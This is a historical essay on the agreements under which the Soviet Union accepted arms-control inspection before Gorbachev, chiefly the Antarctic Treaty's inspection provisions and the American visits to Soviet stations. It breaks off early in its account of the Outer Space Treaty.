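# Soviet acceptance of inspection before Gorbachev: Antarctica, outer space, the seabed, nuclear safeguards and peaceful nuclear explosions

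## What Moscow usually refused, and what counts as an exception

In arms negotiations between 1946 and 1985, the Soviet Union and the Western powers argued persistently over how each side would check that the other kept its word. Western governments, above all the United States, wanted inspectors on the ground. Soviet governments usually refused to admit them, arguing that foreign inspectors would be spies as long as the country still had its weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev abandoned that policy after becoming Soviet leader in March 1985, and by 1988 American inspectors were visiting Soviet missile bases.

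Moscow made exceptions even before Gorbachev, signing a handful of agreements that allowed inspection of stations in Antarctica, bases on the Moon, installations on the ocean floor, civil nuclear plants, and the sites of nuclear explosions used for engineering. How much these agreements conceded depends on what Moscow usually refused and why.

### The terms

In an on-site inspection, people sent by another state or an international body examine a place or an activity. Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Verification and implementation*, an online course on arms control, distinguishes routine inspections, which follow a schedule, from challenge inspections, which one party demands because it suspects a breach. Baseline inspections establish how much there is to count at the start. Some treaties use "observer" for a person sent by one party to check another's activity on the spot.

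The alternative to inspection is national technical means, a state's own instruments for remote monitoring, such as satellites and seismic stations, which need no entry to the other side's territory. Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), Soviet Foreign Ministry officials writing for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), said in *Verification* that the merit of these means is that a state can check on its rival without intruding on military or commercial secrets. They also admitted that many states have no such instruments and that even excellent ones cannot settle every dispute about compliance. The two American–Soviet agreements on long-range nuclear arms, SALT I of 1972 and SALT II of 1979, relied on national technical means and provided for no inspectors.

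Safeguards are a system of accounting for nuclear material, with inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, they are meant to detect in good time any diversion of significant quantities of material from peaceful use to weapons, and to deter it through the risk of discovery. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, so this obligation did not apply to it.

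A kiloton (kt) is the explosive energy of 1,000 tons of TNT; the Hiroshima bomb released roughly 15 kilotons. A peaceful nuclear explosion (PNE) is one set off for engineering or industrial work, such as excavation or putting out a gas-well fire.

### Disarmament first, and control in proportion

The United States and the Soviet Union first disagreed over whether control or disarmament should come first. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to take charge of every phase of atomic energy. Control would take effect in stages, and the United States would hand over its own atomic activities stage by stage. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons at once, with methods of enforcing it to follow. *The politics of verification*,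 a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces most of the later deadlock to this exchange. The Americans considered a promise to disarm empty without assured control, while the Soviets saw control without disarmament as close to espionage. Another study, *Arms Inspection*, sums up the Soviet position as "no more control than there is disarmament" and the American one as "no more disarmament than there is control".

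Moscow had no atomic bomb in 1946. Kokeyev and Androsov acknowledge that Soviet diplomats wanted proposals that would leave their country free to catch up in atomic research if Washington refused a complete ban. In their account, Baruch's plan looked like a way to preserve American superiority while the United States kept its bombs.

Over the following decade this became a general doctrine that the amount of inspection should match the amount of disarmament at each stage and depend on how far the big powers trusted one another. Small cuts would justify little access. Once states had made deep cuts, stopped making nuclear weapons and scrapped their stocks, there would be no more reason to restrict inspection.

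Moscow's reasons for refusing inspection were military. In the 1950s and 1960s the Soviet Union was the weaker nuclear power, so it depended more on its opponent not knowing where its forces were. Inspectors or cameras would reveal those locations, and without disarmament the United States would keep the same weapons and gain a better list of targets. The clearest case was President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal of July 1955, which would have let the two countries freely photograph each other's territory from aircraft. The Soviet government rejected it on the ground that the photographs would help the United States aim a disarming first strike.

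The objection had substance. American documents that SIPRI draws on indicate that in 1955 the United States already had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces, and that its main obstacle was poor information about where to aim them. Open Skies would have supplied that information. The same documents show that senior American officials feared a Soviet surprise attack, so the proposal could be both an honest attempt at reassurance and a help to American target planners. It is hard to see how Soviet leaders could have accepted the reassurance without also giving up the targeting information.

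Nikita Khrushchev gave the doctrine its best-known statement at the UN General Assembly on 18 September 1959, when he declared himself for disarmament under control and "against control without disarmament" (Khrushchev, *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1959). He argued that under partial disarmament states could still attack one another with the weapons they kept, so no state could reveal its defences without harming itself. He proposed general and complete disarmament within four years, which would abolish all armies and weapons except those of lightly armed police. Control would grow with each stage and become complete at the end, when states would "have nothing to hide from each other".

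Two years later John McCloy, President Kennedy's adviser on disarmament, pressed Khrushchev on inspection. *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), the Soviet minutes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, shows that Khrushchev would not yield on a nuclear test ban alone. He argued that inspection groups that "roam throughout the entire country" would do the American general staff's work for it while both stockpiles kept growing. For general disarmament he offered nearly everything. Inspectors could enter factories and scientific institutions, no state would have a veto, and inspection would take place during disarmament as well as after it.

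McCloy objected that inspectors who watched only the destruction of weapons could not work out how many remained, which was the number that mattered for everyone's safety. If a country begins with *a* weapons and destroys *b* of them, the inspectors learn *b*, but they cannot calculate the remainder, *a − b*, unless they also know *a*. They would therefore have to look at the weapons the country was keeping, from the beginning, and Soviet doctrine ruled that out. Khrushchev answered that nobody could find hidden bombs anyway, and that bombs would lose their importance once states had destroyed the missiles, aircraft and bases that could deliver them. McCloy replied that a state could hide missiles as well, and that in a disarmed world a single concealed bomb might be decisive.

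Neither man persuaded the other, and the disagreement continued even after a formal agreement. On 20 September 1961 the two governments agreed on a joint statement of principles for disarmament talks, under which inspectors would have "unrestricted access without veto to all places as necessary". Valerian Zorin, the Soviet negotiator, had by then accepted all but one sentence of the American draft, according to the notes to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations* (1961). In a letter the same day, McCloy gave the American view of the disputed point, which was that inspectors must verify the forces a state kept as well as those it gave up. Zorin replied that his government favoured the strictest control over disarmament but opposed "control over armaments".

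McCloy seems to have had the stronger argument. Tying inspection to disarmament works tolerably if disarmament can start without inspection, but neither side would take a large first step without it. The Soviet offer of complete inspection was also conditional on a programme that SIPRI calls a guaranteed non-starter, so Moscow could make it at little risk. The fear behind the doctrine may still have been sincere, but because there was very little disarmament, "control in proportion to disarmament" meant very little control in practice.

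### How firm the refusal was

Moscow was sometimes willing to discuss on-site inspection, contrary to occasional claims by Western officials that it never would. According to SIPRI figures from one compilation of proposals in the arms control negotiations, the Soviet Union had made nine that dealt with verification, six of them with some intrusive element. The United States had made 22, of which 20 had such an element. These counts are weak evidence of either side's sincerity, since both governments put forward schemes that they expected the other to reject.

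The most substantial early offer came on 10 May 1955, when the Soviet delegation to a UN disarmament subcommittee proposed international control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, on the territory of the states concerned and from the first stage of disarmament. The posts were meant to warn of preparations for a surprise attack. The American delegate, James Wadsworth, welcomed what he called a reversal of the Soviet line, though he thought the inspection still inadequate. Washington then suspended the talks against Soviet wishes, proposed Open Skies two months later at the Geneva summit, and then withdrew its pre-summit positions. Moscow later offered a small annual quota of inspections under a test ban, but this also came to nothing.

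The Soviet Union had not always been hostile to inspectors. In March 1928 it submitted a draft treaty on arms reduction that provided for international on-site inspection wherever there was well-founded suspicion of a breach. Western states voted it down the next year, and Kokeyev and Androsov cite State Department instructions from 1926 that the United States would not tolerate inspection by foreign bodies. They have an obvious interest in pointing this out, and as officials of a government that had just reversed its policy, they had reason both to excuse the old policy and to put it behind them. Their account is most persuasive when it concedes, unflatteringly, that a reasoned distrust of inspection hardened under Western pressure into a "stable bias" that lasted until the late 1980s, well after the military weakness that had justified it was gone.

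American readers often met a blunter version of the Soviet case. According to Quester (1972) in *Soviet Policy on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Moscow almost always replied that inspection amounted to espionage and that states acting in good faith would carry out an agreement without foreign police. Until 1963 it also opposed the IAEA's inspection work. The espionage argument went further than the doctrine of proportion, which allowed for inspectors eventually, and Soviet diplomats seem to have used whichever version suited the occasion.

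### What counts as an exception

Given that doctrine, an exception is an agreement Moscow signed that provided for some kind of inspection without first requiring general disarmament. Six agreements qualify. Offers that never became agreements, such as the 1955 proposal for control posts, do not, though they are useful evidence of what Moscow might have accepted.

| Agreement | Signed |
|---|---|
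| Antarctic Treaty | 1 December 1959 |
| Outer Space Treaty | 27 January 1967 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1 July 1968 |
| Seabed Treaty | 11 February 1971 |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | 28 May 1976 |
| Soviet safeguards agreement with the IAEA | 21 February 1985 |

Western officers had been driving around Soviet-held territory in Germany since the 1940s. The wartime Allies had agreed, in a text reproduced by the online archive CVCE, that each commander-in-chief in the occupied country would have representatives of the others attached to him for liaison. Britain arranged a permanent military liaison mission with the Soviet command in September 1946, and the United States and France followed in April 1947. *Huebner-Malinin Agreement creates Military Liaison Missions* (Stewart, 2022), by a US Army historian, describes fourteen accredited Americans who toured East Germany in pairs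 without escort, barred only from places where military units were stationed. As relations worsened, the missions turned from liaison to collecting intelligence, which if anything supported the Soviet belief that foreign officers would use their access to spy. At a meeting in April 1962, recorded in the CIA's *Brief of Report of Meetings Between the Commanders in Chief* (1962), the American commander complained of about sixty incidents in two and a half years, with shots fired in five or six, before both sides agreed to continue under the 1947 terms. The missions lasted until 1990, but they were part of the occupation of Germany rather than arms control, since they had no arms limit to verify.

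The six agreements differ so much that to call them all "acceptance of inspection" says little. Four questions help to tell them apart.

1. Was the inspected place on Soviet territory?
2. Was access a right, or did it need the host's consent?
3. Did the arrangement enter into force?
4. Was it ever used on a Soviet site?

Territory comes first because the doctrine was largely about targets inside the Soviet Union. A government can accept inspection of a remote station or another country's reactor without revealing the position of any missile at home. The fourth question uses the wider word "site" because a Soviet installation may stand outside Soviet territory.

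Consent matters because a host with the right to refuse a visit has given up much less than one that must accept it, even if the treaty calls both "inspection". Reciprocity, the condition that each side grants the access it receives, complicates the comparison because two states with identical legal rights can carry very different burdens, for instance if one has a dozen installations to open and the other has none.

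It matters whether an agreement entered into force and whether its inspection rights were used, because a signature shows only what a government was willing to promise. Only an actual visit could show whether Soviet officials would admit a foreign inspector who had a right to enter.

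## The Antarctic Treaty: free access at any time, and how it was used

The Antarctic Treaty was the first arms control treaty under which the Soviet Union accepted foreign inspectors, and no later Soviet agreement before 1985 gave inspectors as much freedom. Twelve governments signed the treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959. Seven of them (Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway) claimed territory on the continent. The other five, including the United States and the Soviet Union, had made no claim.

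The treaty reserves the area south of 60 degrees south for peaceful purposes. It forbids military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests there, along with all nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. Governments may still use soldiers, naval ships and military aircraft for research or other peaceful purposes, so an inspector cannot treat their presence as proof of a breach.

### What Article VII allows

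Article VII of the United Nations' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961) lets every party entitled to attend the treaty's regular consultative meetings appoint observers. The twelve original signatories hold that right permanently, but a state that joins later holds it only while it does substantial research in Antarctica, for example by running a station or sending an expedition. In 1977 Poland became the first newcomer to qualify, and by the end of 1983 sixteen states could inspect.

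Each of these governments chooses its own observers, who must be its nationals, and tells the others their names. No other government has to approve the choice, and the inspecting state does not have to go through an international body. William Muntean, a former State Department official who led an American inspection in 2020, explains in *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, that the United States insisted on being able to inspect alone because it had found joint inspections with other countries difficult during the Korean War.

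Once appointed, an observer has "complete freedom of access at any time to any or all areas of Antarctica". This includes every station and installation and the equipment in them. It also includes ships and aircraft, but only where they load or unload cargo or people, and the treaty does not change states' rights on the high seas. The inspecting state does not have to give warning or explain its choice of station, and Article VII sets no annual quota. Nor does the state need evidence of a breach, whereas most inspection schemes of the period required a trigger, such as a suspicious earthquake signal under a test ban.

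The same governments may also observe any part of Antarctica from the air at any time. The Soviet Union, which had rejected Open Skies in 1955, thereby accepted unrestricted flights over a continent where it had no military targets to hide.

The last part of Article VII makes inspection practicable by requiring notice. Every party must tell the others in advance about:

- all expeditions to or within Antarctica by its ships or nationals, and all those that its territory serves as a base or starting point for;
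- all stations that its nationals occupy;
- any military personnel or equipment it means to bring in for the peaceful uses that the treaty permits.

These declarations give inspectors a list to check against. If a team found an undeclared station or unannounced soldiers, that alone would be a breach, and the team would not need to prove what they were for. The UN Secretary-General's study *Question of Antarctica* (1984) adds that the notices proved very useful to scientists and made it easier to help stranded expeditions.

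Two other provisions protect the right to inspect from obstruction. Article VIII makes observers answerable only to the courts of their own country for anything they do on duty in Antarctica, so a host cannot arrest an inspector. Article IX allows states to inspect from the day the treaty enters into force, whether or not they have agreed on detailed procedures, which meant a government could not delay inspection by arguing about the rules.

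The treaty is much weaker on what happens after a violation is found. Observers' reports go to the consultative parties, and governments in a dispute must consult one another. They can take the dispute to the International Court of Justice only if they all consent. An inspector who found a missile at a station could tell the other governments, but the treaty provides no penalty and no body to order the missile's removal.

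### Inspection on land that belonged to nobody in particular

Inspection would have been far more delicate if it had required anyone to decide who owned the land. Seven states claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims, and both left open the possibility of making their own.

Article IV set these disputes aside without settling them. Nothing in the treaty counts as giving up a claim or a basis for a future claim, or affects whether one state recognises another's claim. While the treaty is in force, no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing done in Antarctica can strengthen or weaken a claim.

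For example, Mirny, the main Soviet base, stood in the sector that Australia claims. Australia could not cite a visit by its observers as evidence that it governed the area, and Soviet staff could let them in without acknowledging Australian authority. American observers could go there without asking Australia's permission and without implying that Australia lacked sovereignty. Each government could therefore tell its public that its legal position had not changed.

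The arrangement also appealed to Moscow because an observer at Mirny crossed no Soviet frontier. The treaty can be reconciled with the doctrine of control in proportion to disarmament, which Khrushchev had restated at the United Nations ten weeks before his government signed. States kept no weapons in Antarctica, so full control accompanied full disarmament, and there were no retained weapons whose inspection could be disputed, as McCloy and Zorin would dispute it in 1961. This consistency with doctrine does not fully explain Soviet consent, since Moscow declined to accept the same right of access for outer space, where the military facts were not very different.

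### The bargaining of 1958–59

On 2 May 1958, the United States invited eleven other governments to negotiate an Antarctic treaty. According to *One century of US policy toward Antarctica* (Muntean, 2025), President Eisenhower sided with the State Department, which wanted to include the Soviet Union, despite the concerns of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Eisenhower had also just decided against an American territorial claim, which the US government had been quietly considering for about two decades.

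The twelve governments then met privately in Washington to prepare a conference. The United States proposed draft articles in November 1958, and by 13 May 1959 the governments had met 46 times. American and Soviet diplomats also talked directly. On 28 April 1959 Paul Daniels, the State Department's special adviser on Antarctica, and Yuri Filippov, first secretary at the Soviet embassy, agreed that both sides might accept removing any limit on the number of observers. Such a limit would have given Moscow a simple way to restrict inspection.

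Two weeks later the Soviet ambassador, Mikhail Menshikov, invited Daniels to lunch. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959), Menshikov raised Antarctica before the meal began and had clearly studied the subject. He did not at that time "foresee any major difficulties" over inspection, the usual obstacle in Soviet–American arms talks. Daniels also suggested wording that would let military personnel serve as inspectors, and Menshikov gave no sign of disagreeing. After two more meetings that week, Daniels concluded that the governments were still divided only over which other states could join the treaty and how to settle disputes.

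The American delegation nevertheless went into the October conference with firm instructions. The U.S. Department of State's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State* made "an effective right of inspection by the U.S. of all activities in Antarctica" a condition of signing. The United States was also not to sign unless the Soviet Union and the seven claimant states did, and the treaty was not to take effect until all eight had ratified it. Menshikov had already accepted the principle of inspection five months before the date of the paper, in an atmosphere that sounds quite relaxed in Daniels's notes, so the American ultimatum does not explain Soviet acceptance.

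American officials wanted inspection to do more than provide security in Antarctica. Herman Phleger, who led the US delegation, later told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that inspection there should give valuable practical experience of international inspection. He hoped that agreements on nuclear testing, surprise attack and general disarmament might follow. *Antarctic arms control as past precedent* (2019) traces this ambition through the treaty's early admirers.

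The Soviet delegation raised inspection during the conference's debate on nuclear explosions. The American draft banned weapons tests but left open whether a state could set off a nuclear device for engineering or research. Australia and Argentina jointly proposed to forbid such non-military explosions, and the disposal of nuclear waste, "except after prior notice to and consultation among" the parties. *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica*, a report of the debate sent in Phleger's name in early November 1959, records that the Soviet delegation wanted to end the sentence before "except", which would turn a conditional permission into a ban. The delegation argued that allowing some explosions would undermine the article on peaceful use and complicate inspection.

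The argument was sound, because under a total ban an inspector can prove a breach by showing that a nuclear explosion took place. If peaceful nuclear explosions are allowed, the inspector must also work out what an explosion was for, and the same device can dig a harbour or test a weapon design. Soviet diplomats could thus reason about how to make a rule easy to verify, and here they did so in favour of the stricter rule.

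Argentina and Chile also favoured a full prohibition, and New Zealand ranked it first among four options. The final text, Article V, bans all nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste in Antarctica. Under the same article, if all the consultative parties later join a wider agreement on nuclear energy, its rules will apply there too.

### What Moscow gained

The Soviet Union got the nuclear-free continent it had asked for, but this was probably a smaller gain than it sounds, because its delegation had told the conference that it could also accept a treaty with no article on the subject.

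A secure place in Antarctica mattered more. Soviet stations stood on land that other countries claimed, and if the claimants had enforced their rights, or if the United States had also claimed a sector, the Russians could have become trespassers. The treaty guaranteed freedom of research across the whole continent and froze the claims. It also gave Moscow a permanent seat at the consultative meetings, where every participating government has to approve a measure before it takes effect. These were considerable advantages for a state with no claim and no friendly neighbour in the southern hemisphere, and Moscow had to accept inspection to get them.

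Inspection was also partly a benefit to Moscow. Peter Beck, a historian of Antarctic diplomacy, describes the continent's military value as negative. In *Fifty years on*, he writes that neither bloc much wanted bases there, but each wanted to be sure that the other would not build any. The *New York Times* warned in October 1959 that the Russians might turn the region into "a kind of Antarctic Albania" and blackmail the southern hemisphere with missiles. Soviet writers worried about what "western imperialists" might do. Beck points out that the missiles and submarines of the day lacked the range for much of this, and that polar conditions would have defeated most of the schemes. Still, a ban that nobody could check would have done little to calm either side, and the right to inspect American stations was worth something to Moscow whether or not it used it.

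Accepting inspection in Antarctica meant giving up little in any case, since Soviet leaders do not seem to have been deeply attached to their programme there. Gan (2009), in *Soviet Antarctic plans after the International Geophysical Year*, contrasts two men who helped shape policy as that year of coordinated research ended in 1958. Aleksei Kosygin, then deputy chairman of the Council of Ministers, represented the political view, and the polar scientist Mikhail Somov the scientific one. Both valued national prestige, but the government tried to cut Antarctic research while it reconsidered its policy, and Somov softened the cuts. In *Implications of Soviet Expansion in Antarctica to the US Position* (1958), the CIA saw only Soviet ambition and predicted that the network would grow to eight or nine stations. By the 1963–64 season the Russians had set up eleven fixed stations in all, but the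 CIA then reported that only four were to run all year. The others were closed or inactive, except for one that Poland had taken over.

Good timing also helped. Vasili Kuznetsov, who signed for the Soviet Union, credited "favourable conditions", which Beck takes to include the scientific cooperation of 1957–58, progress in the Geneva talks on nuclear testing, and Khrushchev's visit to the United States in September 1959. Beck thinks it fortunate that the governments signed about five months before the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and relations collapsed, but this may overstate how fragile the agreement was. The Soviet Union ratified the treaty on 2 November 1960, six months after the U-2 affair, and so confirmed the right of American aircraft to photograph its Antarctic stations at any time. Better relations may have been necessary for the negotiations, but Moscow evidently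 did not see their collapse as a reason to abandon the treaty.

### The US Navy's classified papers

The treaty entered into force on 23 June 1961, and within four months the US Navy was asking what a foreign observer would be allowed to read.

The Navy ships that supplied the American stations each season were open to inspection while they unloaded. The Navy had already limited the code equipment on board to items that a foreigner could see without harm, or whose exposure it could remedy, but this did not protect ordinary classified papers. In October 1961 the Navy reported that the USS *Arneb* was carrying such papers at every level of classification and would continue to unless ordered otherwise. It wanted the State Department to interpret Article VII as allowing inspectors to confirm that the items were papers, but not to read them.

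Owen (1961), in *Memorandum From the Special Assistant for Antarctica, Bureau of International Organization Affairs*, drafted a position along those lines. Observers would have no right to examine the contents of books, documents or other written material. American staff would prevent them from examining anything marked "Secret" or "Confidential" beyond what was needed to see that it was a document. Stations and ships would keep only the minimum of classified papers. Owen sent the draft to the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency for its agreement and remarked that it was one of the first instances of "inspection law". The memorandum is a proposal, so it shows what officials wanted rather than what American crews did.

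Arms controllers now call this kind of arrangement managed access, meaning inspection under rules that let the host protect secrets unrelated to what inspectors are checking. In Owen's version, an inspector looking for weapons must be able to open a locked cabinet, since it might hold a missile part, but may not read any files found inside. Article VII gives this interpretation some support, because it opens stations, ships and equipment to inspection without mentioning documents.

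The case against Owen's rule is that "complete freedom of access" contains no exceptions either, and that documents can be evidence. A cargo list might show that a ship had delivered military equipment that its government never declared. If every state adopted the rule, inspectors would have to find the equipment itself.

Washington had spent fifteen years pressing the Soviet Union to open up, yet the US Navy began to set limits as soon as foreign inspectors became a real possibility. The Soviet Union was plainly not alone in wanting to keep secrets from inspectors, but its problem was much larger. An American captain could protect most of his secrets by leaving papers at home. Soviet commanders could not protect missile bases in their own country that way, because the secret was where the bases were. Antarctica was easy to open partly because governments could decide what to bring there.

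### Inspectors at Vostok and Mirny

New Zealand carried out the first inspection in November and December 1963, visiting three American stations: McMurdo, Byrd and the South Pole. Australian and British teams followed in December, visiting the same three stations and New Zealand's Scott Base. The United States supplied some of their transport and lodging. American bases had therefore received observers from three countries before any American observer entered a Soviet base. Because all the states involved were allies, these visits tested the inspection procedure rather than compliance, but they made it harder for Moscow to present the next round as a hostile act aimed at the Soviet Union.

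The American observers arrived in January 1964 and divided into two groups. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*, John Guthrie, Jack Ruina and Victor Scheffer, with the interpreter Michel Ivy, visited the French, New Zealand and Soviet stations. The other group visited the Argentine, British and Chilean stations. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had instructed the teams to remember that every state active in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative, and that American policy was to keep relations that way.

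On Thursday 9 January Rear-Admiral Reedy, who commanded the Navy's support force, and T. O. Jones, the head of the American research programme, flew to Mirny for a three-hour courtesy call that made inspection easier. Their host was Somov, the scientist who had defended the Soviet programme in 1958 and now led the expedition. A photograph in *American Antarctic Leaders Visit Russian Base* (1964), from The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, records the visit.

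The inspection began three days later at Vostok, deep in the interior. The observers travelled on an American supply flight that also carried naval construction workers and parts for a 130-foot antenna, which the Americans were to build at the Soviet station for a joint study of cosmic rays. The observers slept at the base and returned to McMurdo on a later supply flight. The headline of The Press' *U.S. Observers Visit Mirny* (1964) was premature, since the article explains that the flight to Mirny had been delayed. The observers made the visit within days and were back at McMurdo by 18 January, having seen both Soviet bases, according to The Press' *Antarctic Inspectors* (1964).

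These were real inspections of Soviet sites by officials of the Soviet Union's main rival, under a right that needed no Soviet consent. They were also very comfortable, and the staff at Vostok had good reason to be hospitable because they depended on American aircraft for a shared experiment. Surprise was limited, because nobody reaches the middle of Antarctica unnoticed and the safety of a flight may depend on the people at the station. In 2020 the American practice was to give stations about 36 hours' notice as a courtesy, though the treaty does not require it.

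The inspectors' qualifications suggest that they were looking for missile installations and sham research programmes. The Press' *New U.S. Observers For Antarctica* (1966) lists nine new observers whom the United States appointed in December 1966: an expert on space observation and the design of missiles and rockets; two people from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency; three from the State Department, including its country director for Soviet affairs; an earth scientist; and two specialists in wildlife and marine biology. A team drawn from this list could recognise a missile installation, talk to Soviet staff and judge whether a research programme was genuine. *Failing to learn from inspections* (2015), an editorial in *Antarctic Science*, likewise says that the original purpose of inspection was to make sure that neither superpower turned its stations into military ones, above all by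 installing ballistic missiles.

American officials announced in 1966 that no inspection had revealed any irregularities, and added that they had not expected any.

American observers returned to Soviet stations in at least four later seasons before 1985. The catalogue entry for the U.S. Department of State's *Report of United States observers on inspection of Antarctic stations* (1967) includes Soviet stations without naming them. The inspection described in the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and Department of State's *Report of the 1971 Antarctic inspection* (1971) included Mirny and a Danish cargo ship, the *Nella Dan*, so the treaty's clause on ships was also used. In 1980 a five-person team sailed along the Antarctic Peninsula in a Coast Guard icebreaker and used helicopters to reach six stations. Its leader, Scully, called the visits "official, yet friendly" in *Inspection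 of non-U.S. stations in Antarctica* and found no breach of the treaty's letter or spirit.

| Season | Soviet stations that American observers visited |
|---|---|
| January 1964 | Vostok, Mirny |
| 1966–67 | Not named in the catalogue |
| 1971 | Mirny |
| January 1980 | Bellingshausen |
| January–March 1983 | Leningradskaya, Mirny, Molodezhnaya, Novolazarevskaya |

The 1983 inspection was the most ambitious. Four observers visited fourteen stations belonging to eight countries in about two months. According to the United Nations study, they were warmly received everywhere and concluded that every station was complying with the treaty, but they admitted that they had not had time to see every structure at each one.

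The inspections behind this clean record were infrequent and short. CSIS counts 13 on the whole continent before 1985, or about one every two years, and eight of them were American. The inspectors also had orders to preserve good relations, and a determined cheat might well have hidden something small. The better reason to believe the reports is the lack of any motive to cheat, since a secret base in Antarctica would have been expensive and of little military use. The record is much stronger evidence that Soviet officials would let in American inspectors who had a right to enter. They did so repeatedly from 1964 to 1983, including in 1980 and 1983, when relations between the two governments were very bad.

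### The Soviet Union as an inspector

The United Nations study of October 1984 lists Argentina, Australia, Britain, New Zealand and the United States as the states that had inspected stations under Article VII. On that evidence, the Soviet Union had carried out no inspections in the treaty's first 23 years, although it had the same right to inspect as the Americans and, according to CSIS, was interested in monitoring its Cold War rivals.

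A Soviet team did inspect at some point. An undated photograph, which the New Zealand archive catalogues as Antarctica NZ's *official inspection team from Soviet Union*, shows the visitors in front of the sign at Scott Base. The visit probably took place in the last years of the Soviet Union. CSIS counts twelve countries that inspected during the treaty's first three decades. Seven of them must have started after the five on the United Nations list, and the Soviet Union could easily be one of those seven.

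CSIS suggests that Moscow held back from inspecting because of its general stance against inspections. That seems right, since a government that publicly called inspectors spies would have weakened its case by sending its own. Expense is a less convincing reason, because the Soviet Union supplied several stations every year and had ships in the area. Moscow may also have felt little need to inspect, because the treaty provides for exchanges of scientists between stations, and a visiting scientist can learn more in months than an inspector can overnight.

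Both countries had the same legal right to inspect, but they used it unevenly. American observers visited Soviet stations in at least five seasons, while the Soviet Union did not inspect American stations before 1985. It accepted this imbalance without any recorded protest. Nor did it oppose inspection in Antarctica as such. In July 1978, when the consultative parties were drafting a convention to protect the region's marine life, the Soviet delegation itself submitted an article requiring the parties to set up a system of observation and inspection (the Antarctic Treaty Special Consultative Meeting's *Proposal Submitted by the Delegation of the United Soviet Socialist Republics* (1978)). The proposal left the details to a future commission, and it concerned fishing rather than weapons.

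### Inspections of Russian stations since then

Inspections became more common after 1985, and more countries took part. By early 2024 there had been 60 since 1961. A joint team from New Zealand and Britain visited Bellingshausen in January 1989 (catalogue entry for New Zealand Ministry of External Relations and Trade and UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Antarctic Treaty*, 1989). Inspectors have continued to visit Russian stations. Britain, Peru and Australia inspected some in 2005 during a tour of the Antarctic Peninsula, and boarded a Russian tourist ship, the *Professor Molchanov* (Australian Antarctic Division, *Treaty inspections*). In early 2020 Australian observers went to Molodezhnaya, which the Americans had visited in 1983 (Australian Antarctic Division, *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020*, 2020).

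States also use the right of aerial observation. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Oates Land to inland* describes how an Australian team in 2011 made about twenty low passes over one station in 50 minutes and took photographs from the aircraft's open rear ramp.

Russia eventually joined the United States in carrying out inspections. In January 2012 a joint group based at McMurdo visited an Italian station, a French–Italian one and Scott Base. TASS, the Russian news agency, called it the first joint inspection by the two countries, and they carried out another that December.

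Governments have complied less well with the duty to give notice. CSIS found in 2024 that only 10 of the 29 consultative parties had filed their annual report in each of the previous ten years, and that hardly any reported military personnel and equipment, which the treaty expressly requires. Governments have also resisted any obligation to act on what inspectors tell them. In 2014 nine countries summarized the lessons of a decade of inspections, most of them about matters such as fire alarms, waste and shared power supplies. Some parties objected that having to report on their response would infringe national sovereignty, and the consultative meeting adopted almost none of the proposals.

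## The Outer Space Treaty: visits to bases on the Moon that did not exist

Two years after American observers first inspected Soviet bases in Antarctica, American diplomats asked for the same right on the Moon. They obtained a weaker version in the Outer Space Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed on 27 January 1967. The treaty, which is the basic law for human activity beyond the Earth, bars states from claiming territory there, putting nuclear weapons in orbit or building military bases on the Moon. Article XII allows the parties to visit one another's installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, such as planets and asteroids.

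When negotiations opened in July 1966, the Moon had no installations to visit. Two robotic probes had made soft landings there that year, the Soviet Luna 9 in February and the American Surveyor 1 in June. Both governments were working to send people and wanted rules in place before anyone arrived.

### What Article XII allows

Article XII opens "all stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles" on celestial bodies to representatives of the other parties "on a basis of reciprocity". Visitors must give "reasonable advance notice", so that the two sides can consult, take safety precautions and avoid disturbing normal work.

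The article opens about as broad a range of things to visitors as the Antarctic Treaty does, including buildings, parked spacecraft and the equipment inside them. It covers a spacecraft standing on the Moon but not one in orbit. The visiting state needs no evidence of a breach, and the article sets no limit on the number of visits.

The wording on notice is looser. The article does not define "reasonable" in hours or days, or specify what happens if the consultations fail. A host that wanted to keep visitors out would probably exploit these gaps first.

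Article I also guarantees free access to all areas of celestial bodies, and Article II forbids states to claim any part of them. A government therefore cannot close off the ground around its station, but a visitor wanting to go inside must rely on Article XII. Dembling and Arons (1967), in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty*, conclude that the conditions in Article XII take precedence over the general guarantee of free access. Both were NASA lawyers, so their account favours the American side, though they quote the other delegations at length.

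An inspector on the Moon would also know less beforehand than one in Antarctica, where governments must declare their stations in advance. The United States wanted to require governments to report the nature, conduct and location of all activities on celestial bodies. The Soviet delegation would accept only voluntary reporting. Under the compromise, Article XI, governments agree to report as far as is "feasible and practicable", which leaves much to their discretion.

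### Access at all times, or at an agreed time

President Lyndon Johnson called for a treaty on the Moon on 7 May 1966. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, made a similar proposal on 30 May, and both governments submitted drafts on 16 June. The 28-country legal subcommittee of the UN's outer space committee worked on them in Geneva from 12 July to 4 August and in New York from 12 to 16 September. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, led the US delegation, and Platon Morozov led the Soviet one.

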